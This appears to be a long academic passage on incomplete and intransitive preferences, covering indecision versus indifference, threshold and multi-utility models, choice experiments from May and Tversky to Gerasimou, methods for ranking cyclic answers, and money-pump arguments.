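In *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations* (1999), Bryan Caplan challenged the first step of Rothbard's argument. He saw no reason to suppose that people have only the preferences their actions demonstrate. Someone who puts on a green sweater when a blue one is also available may have preferred the green one or may not have cared, and that person can know which, even if an observer can't. Caplan found it odd for Austrians to deny this, since they generally reject the idea that economists should study only outward behaviour.

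Nozick and Caplan give good reasons to believe that indifference exists, but Rothbard was right that no single choice demonstrates it. Even the milkshake experiment recorded only choices on either side of a tie, so the tie itself had to be inferred. The pumps could narrow the gap between those choices to the smallest difference the participants could taste. In the running example, the bicycle is the only option between the guitar and the laptop, so the gap can't be narrowed as far.

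## Indecision and how it differs from indifference

When a person can't choose between two bundles, as at the end of Pareto's imagined experiment, a small improvement to one of them can help show whether the person is indifferent or undecided. Suppose someone can't choose between the bicycle and the laptop, and a researcher adds £20 to the laptop. If the person was indifferent, they will now choose the laptop, because it was as good as the bicycle without the £20 and is better with it. If they still can't choose, they were probably undecided.

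£20 can understandably make no difference to someone torn between cycling to work and having a computer at home, because they aren't weighing two amounts of the same thing. The economist Michael Mandler likewise points out in *Economics without Preferences* that improving one of two options a person can't compare doesn't necessarily make it better than the other.

The test is not conclusive, because it assumes that indifference is transitive. The person might insist that the bicycle is exactly as good as the laptop and exactly as good as the laptop with £20. Their preferences would then be complete but not transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which conditions of rationality such arguments need to show that preferences are incomplete. They add that the arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and arguably reveal one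 only if the preferences are complete. An undecided person who can have any of the three options may take either the bicycle or the laptop with £20 without passing over anything they prefer.

### A cycle with only one preference in it

Now suppose the researcher uses forced choices. The undecided person has to name an option in each pair, and their answers are as follows:

- the bicycle over the laptop with £20
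- the laptop with £20 over the laptop
- the laptop over the bicycle

These answers form a cycle, but only the second expresses a preference. The person was undecided about the other two pairs and answered because they had to. If they toss a fair coin whenever they are undecided, this cycle appears one time in four.

Complete indifference can explain a cycle among the guitar, the bicycle and the laptop, but it can't explain this cycle if the person prefers more money to less. The three answers would make the bicycle at least as good as the laptop with £20, and the laptop alone at least as good as the bicycle. Since the laptop with £20 is better than the laptop alone, the bicycle would be better than itself. So no utility function that rises with money fits the answers, even if the researcher takes each one to mean only that the chosen option is at least as good as the other. Cycles can have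 other causes, but a researcher who finds one shouldn't assume that the person holds contradictory preferences.

### Differences too small to notice

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce offered another explanation for such answers in 1956. His example is a coffee drinker who prefers one cube of sugar to five. Suppose there are 401 cups running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they have no preference between them. If "no preference" meant "equally good", the first and last cups would be equally good too, but the drinker clearly prefers the first.

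In the simplest version of Luce's model, the person has one utility function u and a threshold t, and prefers A to B only when u(A) − u(B) is greater than t. Preferences of this kind are called semiorders. In 1958 Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that preferences over a finite list have this form if nobody prefers an option to itself and two further conditions hold:

- If the person prefers A to B and C to D, they also prefer A to D or C to B.
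- If the person prefers A to B and B to C, then for any other option D they prefer A to D or D to C.

The second condition holds because A and C are more than two thresholds apart, so D can't be within one threshold of both. Researchers can also use this condition to separate Luce's explanation from indecision. The threshold model can explain why £20 doesn't settle the choice between the bicycle and the laptop, because the bicycle may lie between the laptop and the laptop with £20. But if the person prefers the laptop with £40 to the laptop with £20, and the laptop with £20 to the laptop alone, yet can't choose between the bicycle and any of the three, no threshold can explain their responses.

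If a threshold does fit, near-ties give some information about the distances between utilities. A preference shows that two utilities differ by more than t, and the absence of one shows that they differ by t or less. For example, two people might both value the guitar at 2, the bicycle at 3 and the laptop at 4, and both may say when they have no preference, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other 1.5.

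The first person has a preference in all 28 pairs, because no two of the eight bundles differ by less than 1 in utility. Beyond the order of the bundles, the answers show only that every gap is larger than the threshold. Any utility function with the right order meets this condition once we multiply it by a large enough number, so the threshold adds no information beyond the order, and the same triangle of values still fits.

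The second person has no preference in five pairs: g and b, b and l, l and gb, gb and gl, and gl and bl. If utility is additive and measured in thresholds, these answers imply the following.

| Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|
| g over nothing | g > 1 |
| l over g | l > g + 1 |
| no preference between b and l | l ≤ b + 1 |
| no preference between g and b | b ≤ g + 1 |
| no preference between gb and l | g + b ≤ l + 1 |

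The second and third rows show that the bicycle is worth more than the guitar, although the person can't choose between them. The third and fourth rows give l ≤ g + 2, and the third and fifth give g ≤ 2. Together with the first two rows, these limits place the guitar's value between one third and two thirds of the laptop's, so the researcher learns more from this person than from someone who notices smaller differences.

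This relies on the threshold being the same for every pair. People who can tell two sums of money apart to the penny may still struggle to rank two guitars. If the threshold can vary from pair to pair, a near-tie no longer corresponds to a fixed difference in utility. Forced choices don't record near-ties at all, because the person has to name one option even when the difference is too small to notice.

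### Several utility functions at once

In multi-utility models, a person has no trouble noticing differences between options but judges them by a set of utility functions instead of just one. They prefer A to B only if every function ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher. They are indifferent if every function gives A and B the same value, and undecided if the functions disagree about which is better.

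Robert Aumann studied expected utility without the completeness axiom in 1962. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy the other usual axioms, including a suitable form of continuity, some set of utility functions represents them. The person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

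Consider someone with two additive functions that agree about the guitar but disagree about the other two items.

| Bundle | g = 2, b = 3, l = 4 | g = 2, b = 4, l = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| g | 2 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 4 |
| l | 4 | 3 |
| gb | 5 | 6 |
| gl | 6 | 5 |
| bl | 7 | 7 |
| gbl | 9 | 9 |

The two columns rank 26 of the 28 pairs the same way. The person is undecided only between b and l and between gb and gl. If they are forced to choose and pick l and gl, they give exactly the nine answers of the running example. Those answers therefore can't show whether the person has a firm preference for the laptop over the bicycle.

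If they name b and gb instead, their answers fit the second column. They could also name l and gb, or b and gl. The resulting order is transitive, so a utility function can represent it, but it fails de Finetti's test because adding a guitar to both sides reverses the choice. A researcher would conclude that owning a guitar changes how much the person wants a bicycle or a laptop, although both of their utility functions are additive. If the person tosses a coin for each pair, they give one of these mixed answers half the time. A cycle can't occur on this list, because every other bundle is either better than both options in an undecided pair or worse than both.

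Adding money to one option shows how wide the indecision is. Suppose £100 adds 1 to both functions. Both then rank the laptop above the bicycle only if the laptop comes with more than £100, and likewise for the bicycle over the laptop. A smaller sum with either one, such as £20, leaves the person undecided.

The same thing happens with lotteries. The bicycle is worth 3/9 of the value of gbl on one function and 4/9 on the other. The person prefers the bicycle to a lottery that gives gbl with a chance below 1/3 and otherwise nothing. They prefer the lottery if the chance is above 4/9, and are undecided in between. A researcher who repeatedly halves the range with forced choices gets firm answers at 1/2 and 1/4, but the third question, at 3/8, falls in the undecided range. From then on, her search may depend on random answers. After five questions she has an interval 1/32 of the scale wide,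 even though the person has no single value for the bicycle.

If the person can say "undecided", the researcher can find both ends of the range. With answers about every lottery, she can identify the set of utility functions, apart from changes that never affect whether the functions agree. For example, she could change the zero or unit of a function, or add the average of the two functions in the table (g = 2 and b = l = 3.5), which agrees with them whenever they agree with each other.

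Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that incomplete preferences determine a person's well-being only to within an interval. This is awkward for a policymaker who needs a single number. Turning the intervals into a complete ranking of people requires settling comparisons that those people left open, which Burone and Decancq regard as an unavoidable value judgement.

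In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) describe each person with two relations. The first contains the comparisons the person is sure of, and it is transitive but may be incomplete. The second contains the choices an observer sees when the person has to choose between two options, and it is complete but may contain cycles. The person's choices always agree with the comparisons they are sure of, and if they choose x over y and are sure that y is at least as good as z, they are also willing to choose x over z. Nishimura and Ok prove that every such pair of relations comes from a set of rankings. The person is sure of a comparison when all the rankings agree on it, and may make a choice when at least one ranking supports it.

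This implies that someone in the £20 cycle who takes the bicycle over the laptop plus £20 must also be willing to take the bicycle over the laptop alone. They named the laptop when the researcher asked, but if she repeats the question, they should sometimes name the bicycle. A person who gives the same cyclic answers every time doesn't fit the model.

### Detecting indecision from choices

In 2006 Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a way to tell indifference from indecision from choices alone. Gerasimou (2021) sets out their criterion in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*. A person sees a list of options and may choose several, meaning they would be content with any of the ones they chose. They choose every option that is not worse than another on the list. The table shows what this implies for someone who has no preference between the bicycle and the laptop.

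| List | If indifferent | If undecided |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle, laptop | both | both |
| bicycle, laptop, laptop with £20 | laptop with £20 | bicycle, laptop with £20 |

An indifferent person always chooses or rejects the bicycle and the laptop together. An undecided person chooses the laptop from the first list but rejects it from the second, where they still choose the bicycle. According to Eliaz and Ok, this kind of reversal reveals indecision.

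The criterion can detect indecision only if there is a third option that the person can rank against one of the two but not the other. The laptop with £20 is such an option, but none of the eight bundles is. The person with two utility functions ranks every other bundle above both b and l or below both, so they choose or reject b and l together from every list of bundles. They therefore look indifferent by this criterion, and their choices are exactly those of someone with the single utility function g = 2, b = l = 3.5. A questionnaire with one button marked "tie" would also fail to distinguish indecision from indifference.

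Gerasimou objects more generally that if this model can explain a person's choices with some indifference, it can also explain them with none, by treating the person as undecided in every pair without a strict preference. To infer indifference, Eliaz and Ok have to assume that the person is undecided only where a suitable third option exists.

Gerasimou prefers a model in which people may postpone choosing. They choose from the options that are at least as good as everything else on the list, and postpone if there are none. Someone indifferent between the bicycle and the laptop accepts either, but someone undecided postpones. The model can distinguish indifference from indecision even for the eight bundles, provided the researcher lets people postpone. It also assumes that people postpone only because they are undecided, when they might be tired.

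### An experiment with gift cards

Gerasimou tested these models on 282 people at the University of St Andrews between 2019 and 2021. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. Each participant saw 50 lists of two, three or four pairs of cards, and could choose as many pairs from each list as they liked. Half the participants had to choose at least one pair from each list, while the rest could also select "I'm not choosing now".

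At the end, the computer picked one list at random, and each participant received one pair of cards from it. They also received £2.40 if they took a pair they had chosen earlier, or £1.20 if they switched to one they had rejected. Anyone who had postponed choosing from that list chose then and received £2.10, so postponing cost 30 pence. Participants who had chosen everything on the list received a random pair from it and £2.40. Participants therefore had no reason to choose everything if they strictly preferred some options to others.

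The lists of two show how forced choice hides indecision.

| Response to a list of two | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Chose one option | 84% | 75% |
| Chose both | 16% | 14% |
| Postponed | – | 12% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three quarters of the decisions people would have postponed became single choices when they had to choose. A researcher would record those choices as preferences.

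Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each participant's 50 decisions. He scored each decision from 0, if the participant chose exactly the options a model predicted, to 1, if the chosen and predicted options didn't overlap. He counted a model as explaining a participant if the scores for all 50 decisions added up to 5 or less. None of the random choosers he simulated scored below 13, so participants were unlikely to pass by luck. He excluded nine participants who always chose everything or always postponed.

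| Best explanation | Had to choose (138 people) | Could postpone (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 44% | 22% |
| Incomplete, choosing anything not worse than another option | 12% | 5% |
| Incomplete, postponing when nothing is best | 0% | 27% |
| None of these | 44% | 45% |

In a summary published with the data, Gerasimou (2026) combines the participants who could postpone choosing with those who had to choose. The models explain about 55 per cent of participants, 33 per cent by complete preferences and 22 per cent by incomplete ones. He favoured complete preferences when two models fitted equally well. Incomplete preferences were the best explanation for a third of those who could postpone but only an eighth of those who had to choose, so much of the indecision became visible only when people could express it.

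Indifference was even more common than indecision. Among the participants whose choices one of the models explained, nearly 80 per cent were indifferent between at least two of the six options. Of the 37 who postponed choosing when no option was best, 30 were also indifferent between some options. Requiring a single choice from every pair would have misrecorded the preferences of most of these people.

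The percentages are more reliable than the classification of any individual. Gerasimou also split the decisions into halves. Of the 74 participants he had classified in the group that could postpone, only 15 fitted the same model in both halves and overall. Seventeen went from incomplete preferences in the first half to complete ones in the second, and eight went the other way. He suggests that some people worked out what they liked as they went along. The models also left 45 per cent of participants unexplained, which is hard to ignore.

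Other experiments make it less likely that the gift cards were a special case. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and colleagues (2022) found that most participants who postponed a choice deviated from utility maximization mainly by hesitating, and much less by choosing inconsistently. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) used gambles for money and paid people according to preferences estimated from their choices. They report that 39 per cent expressed incomplete preferences. The share was about the same when participants knew the odds, which suggests that their indecision came mostly from being unsure of their tastes.

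### Does rationality require complete preferences?

Economists usually treat completeness, the requirement that a person can rank any two options, as part of rationality. Mandler argues that they have lost their reason for doing so. When they believed that people weigh amounts of pleasure, they could explain why preferences would be complete. They gave up that psychology after the Second World War but kept completeness, and he says they have not since explained why an individual's preferences should satisfy it. In his view, people whose goods don't provide different amounts of one common benefit may reasonably be undecided about how to rank them.

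The usual objection is that undecided people can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose someone has the laptop and £20, and swaps both for the bicycle because they have no preference between the two options. Later they swap the bicycle for the laptop alone, for the same reason. They end up £20 poorer, even though neither swap went against their preferences.

Mandler accepts that people without preferences can't choose arbitrarily, and says their obvious protection is to keep what they have. Someone who gives up the laptop and £20 only for something they prefer will never make the first swap. Mandler thinks this policy also explains some behaviour that psychologists regard as irrational. Careful people who couldn't rank the mug and the chocolate would have kept whichever Knetsch gave them. Most of his students did keep it, although his procedure may have been part of the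 reason.

Sticking with what one has can mean missing out on gains. A more recent argument models the undecided person as a committee of two, one member for each utility function, either of whom can veto a swap. Suppose the person is equally likely to own the laptop and be offered the bicycle for it, or to own the bicycle and be offered the laptop plus £20. One member vetoes the first swap and the other vetoes the second, so the person ends up with each item half the time. Accepting both swaps would also give them each item half the time, but with an extra £20 whenever they got the laptop.

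If the members agree in advance to accept both swaps, the person ends up with the bicycle half the time, as before, and with the laptop and £20 the other half, instead of the laptop alone. With £20 worth 0.2, the average utility rises from 3.5 to 3.6 on both functions. So the person prefers the agreement to the vetoes, although they are undecided about each swap on its own. If one offer is more common, the members can agree to accept it only some of the time, so that the chance of ending up with the bicycle stays the same.

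Someone who accepts both swaps in effect ranks the bicycle above the laptop and below the laptop with £20. According to the argument, people with incomplete preferences of this kind therefore have a reason to commit to complete ones, and once no gains of this sort remain, a utility function describes what they do.

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that planning ahead gives the same protection. A person can make it a rule never to end up with something they like less than an option they could have had. If they have swapped the laptop and £20 for the bicycle, they then refuse to swap the bicycle for the laptop alone. If they own the laptop and know they could later trade the bicycle for the laptop and £20, they don't keep the laptop. They avoid both the loss and the missed gain, and can remain undecided between the bicycle and the laptop.

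This rule works best when the person knows which offers are coming, and people often don't. Defenders answer that missing £20 because of an unforeseeable offer is bad luck, like not buying a winning lottery ticket, and doesn't show that anything was wrong with the person's preferences. A person who can estimate the chances can also choose between plans instead of single swaps. Critics add that the rule gradually removes the indecision, because someone who has given up the laptop and £20 for the bicycle must from then on act as if the bicycle were better than the laptop alone. That is true, but the person may never face enough choices to settle every pair.

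The committee argument gives people a reason to make commitments when they expect certain offers, but it does not show that indecision is irrational. Such commitments also would not help a researcher learn how much people value the bicycle and the laptop. If the offers had been the laptop for the bicycle, and the bicycle with £20 for the laptop, the same person would have committed to ranking the laptop above the bicycle. Their answers in a comparison would reflect the offers they expected, and they would still have no view about which is better.

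## Intransitive choices

When an undecided person has to name an option, their choices can form a cycle even if few of them reflect real preferences. Suppose instead that someone strictly prefers the laptop to the bicycle, the bicycle to the guitar, and the guitar to the laptop. A utility function u would need u(l) > u(b), u(b) > u(g) and u(g) > u(l). The first two inequalities give u(l) > u(g), which contradicts the third. Adding options can't remove the contradiction, because the same three inequalities would remain. One cycle of strict preferences therefore rules out any utility function, ordinal or cardinal, however consistent the person's other answers are.

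In the running example, if the person preferred the guitar to the laptop and gave the other eight answers as before, no utility function would fit. Nine answers can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and only 48 of them match a ranking that places every bundle above the smaller bundles it contains. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would therefore produce a cycle about nine times in ten.

*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) tested experimentally whether people have utility functions. If utility requires transitivity, researchers can test for a utility function by looking for cycles in a person's choices.

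### How attributes produce a cycle

Coarse options usually differ in several ways, and a person can use different attributes to choose within different pairs. Suppose someone scores three options on three attributes.

| | Use for work | Use outdoors | Use with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Guitar | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In each pair, the person takes the item that is better on more attributes. The laptop beats the bicycle on work and friends, the bicycle beats the guitar on work and outdoor use, and the guitar beats the laptop on outdoor use and friends. These choices form a cycle, even though the rule sounds sensible and the person applies it the same way every time.

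May tested this rule with hypothetical marriage partners. According to Moscati, 62 college students compared three partners, x, y and z, who differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth in the same pattern as the items in the table. The students saw two partners at a time and could not answer "equal". Seventeen chose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

If all 62 students had answered by tossing coins, about 15 would have given cyclic answers, because two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cycles. The 17 cycles observed are therefore weak evidence by number alone. Their direction is better evidence, because all 17 followed the direction that May's rule predicts. With coin tosses, each direction would be equally likely, and all 17 would match the prediction less than once in 100,000 times.

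The students answered each question only once, so the data don't show whether they would have repeated the cycle. Other economists attributed the cycle to the lack of an "equal" option. A student who found all three partners about equally good might have counted attributes just to break the ties.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two candidates' scores differ by more than three points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. If each candidate in a line scores up to three points higher than the one before but has much less experience, the employer prefers each candidate to the next. But the employer prefers the last candidate to the first if their scores differ by more than three points.

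Tversky used five gambles to produce this pattern. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A disc showed each chance as a black sector, without numbers. Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e and choose the better odds.

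Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers showed signs of intransitivity. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. Because people sometimes change their answers, he counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time.

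Six of the eight students broke this condition, and the violations were significant for five of them by Tversky's statistical test. One of the six chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose e over a 17 times. Another student described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it. Asked whether it might make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

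In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept 15 of 36 students and spaced the applicants' scores according to the differences each student seemed to ignore. About 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from transitive students who sometimes varied their answers. When he showed one student his own cycles, the student said he must have made a mistake.

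Tversky's rule produces intransitive choices only when some options differ slightly on the most important attribute, so it may matter less for a guitar, a bicycle and a laptop, which differ a great deal in most respects. May's rule can produce them even when the differences are large. Tversky showed that both rules belong to a much larger family, in which a person compares two options one attribute at a time, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up.

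Choices among the three items depend on how differences turn into advantages. Compared with the bicycle, the laptop is ahead by 1 for work, behind by 2 outdoors and ahead by 1 with friends. If advantages are proportional to differences, the two items tie. If an advantage grows with the square root of the difference, the laptop wins, because 1 + 1 is more than √2. If it grows with the square, the bicycle wins, because 4 is more than 1 + 1. The other two pairs work in the same way, so square roots give May's cycle and squares give the reverse cycle.

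Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes that vary continuously, a person who compares options in this way chooses transitively only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in value. Such a person has an additive utility function. With two attributes, advantages can grow in other ways without breaking transitivity, but both must follow the same curve apart from a change of unit. Any other pattern produces a cycle somewhere among the possible options, although a short list of coarse options may not contain it.

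### How common are true cycles?

A person can break weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. Suppose someone's ranking depends on the day. On a third of days it is laptop, bicycle, guitar, on another third it is bicycle, guitar, laptop, and on the rest it is guitar, laptop, bicycle. Over many days, they choose the laptop over the bicycle two thirds of the time, the bicycle over the guitar two thirds of the time, and the guitar over the laptop two thirds of the time. (Pooling the answers of three people with these rankings has the same effect.)

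Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, therefore tested a different condition. In their model, each choice comes from a strict ranking, but the ranking may vary from one choice to the next. A ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "l over b", "b over g" and "g over l", so the probabilities of these three choices can't add up to more than 2. The person with three rankings just passes, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. Someone who makes the three choices 90, 90 and 30 per cent of the time fails, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

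For up to five options, limits of this kind capture everything the model implies. They are also hard to satisfy by chance. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) reports that, with five options, 12 per cent of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and only 5 per cent fit a mixture of rankings.

When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data from Tversky's eight students, six students' choices fell outside the limits, but only one student's did so by a statistically significant margin. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already corrected Tversky's statistical test of weak stochastic transitivity in 1985 and found that only one of his violations was significant.

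Regenwetter and colleagues ran an experiment with 18 students, without screening anyone. They used three sets of five gambles, and each student chose 20 times between each pair within a set. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, another had equal average payoffs, and the third had whole goods as prizes, such as about 40 coffees or 7 paperback books. One student broke the limits significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the goods set. The goods set comes closest to coarse options, although the chance of winning still rose in small steps of 1/50.

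Their test assumes that a person's choices are independent and that the mixture of rankings stays the same throughout. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, checked these assumptions and found that most participants violated them, apparently because their preferences changed during the study. The test can also miss true cycles. A person who follows May's cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half is equally likely to choose either item in each pair. This person passes the test because the three probabilities add up to 1.5, even though their preferences are never transitive.

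Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, avoided this problem by looking at whole patterns of answers. They assumed that each person has one true pattern, cyclic or not, during a session, but sometimes answers wrongly. They also assumed that each pair has its own error rate e, below one half, and that errors are independent. A person asked about a pair twice then gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 32 per cent of people switch, e must be 0.2. When the questions are repeated, someone with a true cycle should tend to repeat it, but a cycle caused by errors will usually disappear.

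Most students who gave a cycle did not repeat it. Of the 417 students in the first sample, 33 gave a cycle among three of Tversky's gambles on the first round and 53 on the second, but only ten gave the same cycle both times. Five of those ten cycles ran in the opposite direction to Tversky's. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5 per cent of these students had truly cyclic preferences, as did about 1 per cent of another 327 students who considered prizes 100 times as large.

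They suspected that Tversky's discs had made similar chances look the same. In two further samples, of 321 and 340 people, they showed some participants pie charts without numbers and others pie charts with percentages. The estimated share of participants with true cycles was about 6 per cent without numbers and less than 2 per cent with percentages. This suggests that at least some of Tversky's cycles came from a failure to see small differences, which is unlikely with options as distinct as a guitar and a bicycle.

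Birnbaum and Bahra looked for people who applied a threshold rule consistently across related sets of gambles. Only one of their 136 participants had cycles in two sets that such a rule could connect, and that person's other choices contradicted the rule.

There is less evidence on coarse options. Moscati describes a 1957 study in which the sociologist Arnold Rose showed 74 students every pair from a list of 13 crimes and made them choose the more serious crime in each. All but three students gave at least one cycle. When they answered again two months later, more than 90 per cent of the original cycles did not recur. The cycles that recurred involved crimes that the students had ranked close together in a separate task. Rose concluded that almost all the cycles came from carelessness or from having to choose between crimes that seemed equally serious.

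A modern counterpart to May's experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He asked people to choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. They compared four transitive models of choice with four that allow cycles, and reported that all the transitive models explained the choices better.

Researchers can still find cycles when they design the options specially. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries based on a mathematical paradox. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: £2, £4 or £9 in lottery P, £1, £6 or £8 in Q, and £3, £5 or £7 in R. If the draws are independent, there is a five in nine chance that P pays more than Q, and the same chance that Q pays more than R and that R pays more than P. Anyone who always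 takes the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose P over Q, Q over R, and R over P. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern over lotteries of this type, even after allowing for transitive explanations with random variation.

A researcher who finds a cycle in coarse comparisons should repeat the questions before concluding that the person has no utility function. If the cycle disappears, it probably came from an error or a near-tie. If the person keeps giving the same cycle and, when asked, says they are not undecided, no ranking describes their preferences.

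### Drawing a ranking from cyclic answers

Researchers often need a ranking even when the answers contain cycles. The number of cycles gives little idea of how far the answers are from a ranking. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a person prefers the larger of any two whole numbers between 0 and 101, except that they choose 0 over 101. This one exception creates 100 cycles of three numbers, whereas choosing 0 over 2 instead would create only one.

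A better measure is the smallest number of answers that the researcher must reverse to get a consistent ranking. If each answer has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong, the ranking that needs the fewest reversals is also the most likely to have produced the answers. The Kemeny-minimizing estimator of Chambers and colleagues uses the same principle.

Finding this ranking can be hard. A researcher can check all 48 possible rankings of the eight bundles, but 20 unrelated options have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ rankings. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Several rankings may also tie for best. If the person's only cycle is l over b, b over g and g over l, reversing any one of these answers removes it, and each reversal puts a different item at the top of the three.

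Least squares offers a faster method when the researcher has a number for the strength of each choice. Suppose a person rates their preferences as 1 for slight and 2 for clear, and the results are that A beats B by 2, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 1. The researcher looks for utilities whose differences come as close as possible to these margins, by minimizing

(u(A) − u(B) − 2)² + (u(B) − u(C) − 1)² + (u(C) − u(A) − 1)².

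If the utilities must average 0 and the person has compared every pair, each option's utility is the sum of its margins, with losses counted as negative, divided by the number of options. The utilities are (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 for A, (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 for B, and (1 − 1)/3 = 0 for C. Each margin equals the difference between the two options' utilities plus a remainder.

| Choice | Margin | Difference in utility | Remainder |
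|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| B over C | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |

The remainder is the same on every pair and runs around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. This split, called a Hodge decomposition, separates the margins into a part that a utility function can explain and a cyclic part that none can.

The utilities give the ranking A, C, B, which reverses two of the person's choices, B over C and C over A. The ranking A, B, C would have reversed only C over A, and the ranking C, A, B would have reversed only B over C. Least squares puts C in the middle because its win and its loss cancel out, and it puts A and B furthest apart because the margin between them was the largest.

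This ranking means little because the remainders are so large. The squares of the three margins add up to 6. The squared utility differences contribute 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, only a ninth of the total, and the squared remainders contribute the other 16/3. A researcher who reports the ranking without the remainders hides that the person's answers are almost entirely cyclic.

Computers can solve the least-squares equations quickly even for long lists, but the method assumes that the margins measure differences in utility. If "clear" stands for three times the strength of "slight" instead of twice, A's utility rises to 2/3 and B's falls to −2/3. Counting reversals doesn't use strengths, so it avoids this assumption but doesn't estimate how far apart the options are.

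### Money pumps

Many philosophers and economists think that people ought to avoid cyclic preferences. Their best-known argument is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in an early form in 1955. Suppose someone owns the laptop and prefers it to the bicycle, the bicycle to the guitar and the guitar to the laptop, each by enough to pay £1 for the exchange. A trader offers the guitar for the laptop and £1, then the bicycle for the guitar and £1, then the laptop for the bicycle and £1. The person accepts every offer and ends up with the same laptop and £3 less, and the trader can then repeat the offers.

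The argument requires the person to have something small that the trader can take. If the person had no money and could own only the eight bundles, the trader could move the person round the cycle but would gain nothing.

Defenders of cyclic preferences reply that the person has lost nothing by that person's own standards. Every time they paid £1, they got something they preferred to what they gave up. The critic points to one comparison, between having the laptop with the £3 and without it, and ignores the three exchanges the person counts as improvements. To conclude that the person is worse off overall, the critic has to assume that a series of improvements can't lead to something worse. That assumption is close to transitivity, which the argument was meant to support.

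This reply shows that the money pump can't refute someone who sincerely accepts the cycle, but it is less convincing as a defence of the trades. The person also prefers the laptop with £3 to the laptop alone, and could have kept both by refusing to trade. These two options differ only in money, so comparing them doesn't require weighing work against friends or outdoor use, and the person would probably be least willing to give up this preference.

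Foresight can also stop the pump. Suppose the person knows the trader will make exactly three offers. If they had the bicycle at the third offer, they would pay to swap it for the laptop. Taking the bicycle at the second offer would therefore leave them with the laptop, so they keep the guitar, which they prefer to the laptop. Knowing this, they accept the first offer and end up with the guitar for £1, which is a trade they wanted. But foresight doesn't help against offers they don't expect.

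If people discover a cycle in their choices and change one preference to remove it, their new answers will fit a utility function. But the money pump argument gives them no reason to change one preference instead of another, and each possible change leads to a different ranking.

### Utility theories without transitivity

Some theorists keep numerical models of preference but drop transitivity. In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, people choosing between two gambles imagine how each would have turned out. They regret a choice if the other gamble would have paid more, and a large difference causes disproportionately more regret than a small one.

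The scores for the three items can illustrate this if we treat them as prizes in three equally likely events. Someone choosing between the gambles (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) would have a large regret in one event if they took the first, and a small regret in two events if they took the second. If regret grows with the square of the difference between the prizes, they take the second gamble, and the other two comparisons complete a cycle in the opposite direction to May's.

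Experiments in the 1980s and 1990s found more cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts than in the opposite direction. But random errors by people with transitive preferences can produce the same imbalance. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, review later experiments that separate errors from preferences and conclude that the predicted cycles don't appear. Their own experiment used gambles where they thought some people might simplify only some comparisons, and they found that very few participants, if any, had true cycles.

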